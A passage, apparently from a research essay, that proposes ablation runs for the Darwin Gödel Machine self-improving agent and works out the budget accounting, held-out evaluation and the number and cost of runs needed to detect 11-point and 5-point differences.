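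Four versions would test the possible explanations for the gain: the full Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the fixed modifier with an archive, a run in which all children come directly from the initial agent, and a fixed modifier taken from the end of an earlier run. The last version needs two cost totals. The total that excludes the earlier run shows whether the late modifier is better, and the total that includes it shows whether that modifier was worth producing.

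At each budget, the test would rerun the top candidates on fresh tasks before choosing one, then measure the chosen agent on held-out tasks. The reruns would count towards the budget, but the held-out measurement would not, because it isn't part of the search.

The number of runs is the main obstacle. If repeated runs vary as much as in the simulations by He, detecting an 11-point difference between two versions with 80% probability takes about ten runs of each. At $22,000 per run, that is $440,000. At the prices of the DeepSeek rerun, where a full run of 80 agents would cost about $144, it is less than $3,000. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 46 runs of each version, or $13,000 at the DeepSeek prices. (These are calculations for two versions, without the held-out tests.)
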